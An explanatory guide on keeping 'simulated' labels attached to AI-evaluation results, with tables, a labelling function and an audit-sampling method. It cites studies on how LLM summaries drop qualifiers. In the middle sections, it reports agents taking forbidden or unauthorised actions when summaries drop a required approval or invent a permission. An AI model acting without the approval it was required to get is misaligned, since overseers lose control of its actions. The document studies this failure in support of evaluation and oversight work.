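An AI simulation predicts that 88% of Americans would call maternal deaths a serious problem. Aaru generated the answers with software and interviewed no one, and Heartland Forward's release doesn't compare them with real people's answers.

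The headline starts with the method, so an editor who shortens it from the end won't remove the label. The words "predicts" and "would call" also show that the headline describes a model's output. "88% of Americans worry about maternal deaths, AI simulation finds" states the opinion as a fact and puts the label at the end, where it is easiest to cut.

The two results support some claims and not others:

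| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The simulated customers marked 84% of their problems as solved | Yes |
| A new version crashes more often than the old one in this test | Yes, if the team runs both versions with the same simulator and tasks |
| The agent will solve 84% of real customers' problems | No, the team needs results from customers |
| Aaru's model predicts that 88% of Americans see a serious problem | Yes |
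| 88% of Americans see a serious problem | No, a pollster would have to ask them |
| Women are far more likely than men to be extremely concerned | No, and errors for subgroups are often larger than for the total |
| Nearly 60% of Americans have been through complications or know someone who has | No, this needs people's own reports or medical records |

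## Keeping labels attached and auditing them

The support team's disclosure for its 84% figure is about 80 words long. A manager with room for one line on a slide will shorten it, or ask a language model to. The shortened version may omit that there were no real customers, as happened when a local Axios story repeated Aaru's 88% figure.

### What summaries leave out

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether language models keep the limits that scientists put on their conclusions. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes: applying a result to a whole category of people or things, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. A summary of the support pilot would make the first two changes if it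 turned "the agent solved 71% of 200 pilot conversations" into "the agent solves customers' problems".

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broader conclusions than the original texts in 26% to 73% of cases. For 100 medical articles that human experts had also summarized, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

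Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times those with a simple request (95% range 1.1 to 3.3). The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 already had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
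| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also didn't check whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions, so some may have been true. In an evaluation report, though, the past tense may be the only sign that a figure describes a pilot.

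These models date from early 2025 or before. Later studies didn't repeat the experiment, but they found related tendencies in newer models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements without quantities for reporting science, while human respondents disliked them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to make claims more certain when rewording a text. Most of the change came in the first rewrite for scientific texts, but it could build up over several rewrites for medical texts. This build-up is a reason to write each shorter version from the original record instead of from the last summary.

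### Qualifying words under a word limit

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared how well facts and the phrases that qualify them survive when one AI agent summarises a short transcript for another. The study used 36 invented workplace scenarios about privacy. A transcript might contain the fact that an employee can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the qualification that the coordinator mustn't hear about the lawyer. A judge model scored each fact and each qualifying phrase, or *marker*, from 1 (preserved) to 0 (missing).

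The study's abstract reports that marker survival fell from about 0.80 in free-text summaries to about 0.57 under a 25-word limit, while nearly all facts survived. The 0.80 matches only DeepSeek-R1-32B's score, but the abstract omits that qualifier by not naming the model. Without the limit, GPT-5-mini scored 0.98 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.94. Under the limit, the three models scored between 0.56 and 0.69 for markers and at least 0.97 for facts.

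Hedges such as "probably" were one of four marker types. Wang and colleagues report results separately for two models. The scores without the limit are averages over five summary formats.

| What the summary had to keep | GPT-5-mini: no limit | GPT-5-mini: 25 words | DeepSeek: no limit | DeepSeek: 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Who may be told | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
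| What not to disclose | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hedges | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Who supplied the information | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Hedges and notes about who supplied the information most resemble an evaluation label, and they survived least often. But the scores are rough, because the scenarios contained only 14 hedges and 10 such notes. None of the markers described a test result. When the researchers repeated the measurement on 493 cases from another group's privacy dataset, marker survival was 0.47 in free text and 0.28 in short summaries, while fact survival stayed at 0.95 or above.

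A label can also stay in the text but no longer affect decisions. For example, a summary might read, "The 84% comes from simulated users, and we'll compare it with real customers after the launch." This wording mentions the missing comparison but presents it as a formality.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on summaries that reduced a required approval to a minor caveat or left it out. In 128 runs, the agent recognised 6.2% of the time that the missing approval should stop it, and took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the summaries again included the order to stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do meanwhile, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. When they lacked only the order to stop, recognition was 40.6%.

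The size of the effect depends partly on the design, because the agent's instructions allowed it to proceed despite mere caveats. Still, the result is a reason to keep "not for the launch decision" in the label as well as "simulated".

### Labels that summaries invent

A summary can also add a claim that the record doesn't support. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their earlier work. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries, and unsupported permissions in 0.1%. For another model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are lower bounds, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

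These low rates don't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because Chu counted invented statements and Wang and colleagues counted lost ones. A summary that drops the word "simulated" omits a marker without adding an invented statement.

False permissions can do harm even when they are rare. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data. Of the 42 false permissions in the main tests, 18 followed an approval that someone had given and then withdrawn. The support team could make a similar mistake by replacing the judge model it had checked and still writing "checked against human reviewers".

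### Moving the label out of the prose

The most dependable remedy is to let a program copy the class from the source record and print it with the number, so that no writer has to remember it. With the `Score` type from the support team's code, this takes one short function:

```python
def show(score: Score) -> str:
    """Return the value and its class, such as '84%, simulated'."""
    return f"{score.value:.0%}, {score.source.value}"
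```

Having a language model fill in the field is less safe. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, DeepSeek preserved markers slightly better in structured summaries than in free text (0.83 against 0.78), but Qwen preserved them less well (0.85 against 0.94).

Correct fields worked much better. When the researchers supplied a field listing who could receive each fact, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked no private facts in 48 tests each. When they reversed the field's meaning, the models leaked in 44 and 38 tests, about as often as with no marker. The correct fields came from people who annotated the scenarios by hand, and this manual work is the remedy's main drawback. Every tool that handles the number also has to pass the field along with it.

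An easier option is to ask the model specifically to keep the qualifying phrases. Without a tight limit, this raised DeepSeek's marker survival from 0.78 to 0.95, so it may work better than asking for "accuracy". Under tight limits, a stronger instruction helped Qwen but didn't reliably help DeepSeek.

The team should also attach a link to the source record, or a short run number that survives copying as plain text, so that readers can look up whatever a summary left out. Somebody then has to keep the records for as long as the result circulates, and decide who may open files that contain customers' conversations. The class still has to appear beside the result, because a link helps only readers who follow it.

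### A simulated value stays simulated

After a few months in a database, the 84% may start to look like an established fact. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this in AI agents with long-term memory. The rules cover claims such as "you asked me to share this", which an agent makes about itself, its user or the people they deal with. Applying the rules to test results extends them beyond that scope.

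The rule for changing an item's type, which they call *promotion*, works like this:

1. Every stored item has a type. Some types are grounded, such as an observed event or a report from a known person. Others are derived, such as a calculation. The rest are unverified, such as a model's guess or a hypothesis.
2. Nobody can change the type of an existing item. The system creates a new item and lists everything it depends on.
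3. If anything on that list is unverified, the new item can't have a grounded type.
4. An item that depends on nothing else can enter as an observed event only if the system can verify how and when somebody or something recorded it.

The same lists show whether two items are independent. They count as independent only if they trace back to entirely different sources. For the support team, the rules would work out as follows:

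| What happens | Class of the result |
|---|---|
| Someone stores the 84% in a database | Simulated |
| Three documents cite the 84% | Simulated, and still one result |
| Human reviewers grade the same 1,000 conversations | Simulated, because language models still played the customers |
| Reviewers grade a new sample of conversations with real customers | The new result is measured, and the 84% stays simulated |

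A good record in one use doesn't justify promotion either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about what agents learn from experience. Success in one task is evidence that a lesson is useful, but it doesn't justify applying that lesson more broadly. If simulated users have found every crash for six months, the team has a good reason to keep using them to find crashes.

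He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases, 19 of which involved a claim that needed to be blocked or qualified. The system released none of those 19 claims without qualification, and it released all five sound ones. In one of the 19 cases, a simulation log was presented as an observation, and the system blocked it. A simpler rule that relied on source tags released 18 of the 19.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. He and Yu wrote the rules, the cases and the simpler rule themselves. The cases were structured data, so no language model had to find a claim in ordinary prose. Their program also left out some of the checks in the design, including the one in step 4. The test therefore shows that the code follows its rules in those 24 cases. It does not show that ordinary source labels fail 95% of the time, because many of the cases depended on other things, such as expired permissions.

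### When a label needs renewing

A comparison such as "10 points too high" holds for one judge model, one version of the agent and one group of customers. The team has to renew the label when any of these changes, or when people use the number for something new.

| What changed | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| The agent | Have reviewers and the judge model grade fresh conversations with the new version |
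| The judge model or its instructions | Run the new judge on the 200 conversations that reviewers have already read |
| The model that plays the customers | Run the simulation again and report it as a new result |
| The customers | Have reviewers and the judge grade a sample from the new group |
| The decision | Decide whether the known error is small enough, and rewrite the "use it for" part |
| A source turned out to be wrong | Recalculate every figure that depended on it |

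The last row is hard to follow without a list of what each figure depends on. If the team discovers that its reviewers misunderstood their instructions, the 71%, the corrected 70% and the estimated saving of £355,000 are no longer supported. The judge model's 80% still correctly describes what the judge counted, but the team no longer knows how far off it is.

Some changes go unnoticed, such as when a supplier updates a model without changing its name, so each comparison should also have an expiry date. In He and Yu's system, an expired item stays in the record with a "stale" flag. The system also checks the record again when it releases an answer, in case the record has changed since the agent started. The support team could mark expired comparisons "comparison out of date" on its slides and check the slides on the day of the meeting. If comparisons expire too soon, people will extend the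 dates without looking, so the renewal form should ask for the new comparison's figures as well as a new date.

### Tracing a random sample

An audit shows whether people follow these rules. The auditor, who shouldn't be the person who wrote the labels, starts by listing every figure in the company's slides, plans, board papers and web pages. She then checks every figure the launch depends on, followed by a random sample of the rest, picked by a program.

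Before looking at any of the figures, the auditor writes down what counts as an error. An error could be a figure with no source record, a value that differs from the record, a missing or wrong class, or an outdated comparison. She then traces each figure back to the run that produced it. An automatic claim checker can find some of the sources, but a person has to find many of them.

Suppose an auditor checks 60 figures and finds no errors. Some of the others may still be wrong. If a share *p* of all the figures were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the auditor can report an upper 95% bound of about 5% on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of figures checked gives a quick approximation of this bound.

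| Figures checked | Errors found | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If each figure takes ten minutes to check, 60 figures take ten hours and 300 take fifty. For many teams, 60 is a reasonable compromise. A small company may learn more from 60 checks than the table suggests, because if it has only 100 figures, finding no errors in 60 means that probably no more than 3 of the 100 are wrong.

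The bound assumes that the auditor notices every error in her sample. If she misses half of them, the bound rises to nearly 10%. It also assumes that she draws individual figures at random. Sixty figures from the same three slides may share one author and one mistake, so she would learn much less from them about the rest.

Some of the figures will be scores on public benchmarks, and the evidence for these may not exist. In a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that only about 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without a range, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is just chance, though a range wouldn't prove that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. If a benchmark's makers published no range, the support team can't supply one, so the score's label should read "no range published".

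### Testing readers and copies

Readers may misunderstand the slide even when the records are correct, so the auditor can repeat the earlier reader test with 20 colleagues, this time asking which figures came from people. She needs to ask two questions about each figure, "Did real customers take part?" and "Who decided whether the problem was solved?" A single question would have no clear answer for the 80%, where the customers were real but a model did the grading. By the same formula, 20 correct answers about a figure would still be consistent with up to 14% of similar readers getting it wrong.

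Next, she copies the cell containing "84%, simulated" from its table into an email, a chat message and a spreadsheet, then makes a chart from the same data. The word "simulated" will probably still appear in the email. If the chart shows only a bar of height 84, the team should add "simulated" to the name beneath the bar.

She should also test the summaries, since many colleagues will read nothing else. She gives the results table to the company's language model, asks for a 25-word summary 20 times, and counts how many summaries give the 84% without the word "simulated". She excludes summaries that omit the 84%, because they don't show whether the label stays attached to it. When Wang and colleagues passed summaries through three agents, later summaries sometimes lost a private fact along with its marker, so fewer facts leaked even though the markers had survived no better.
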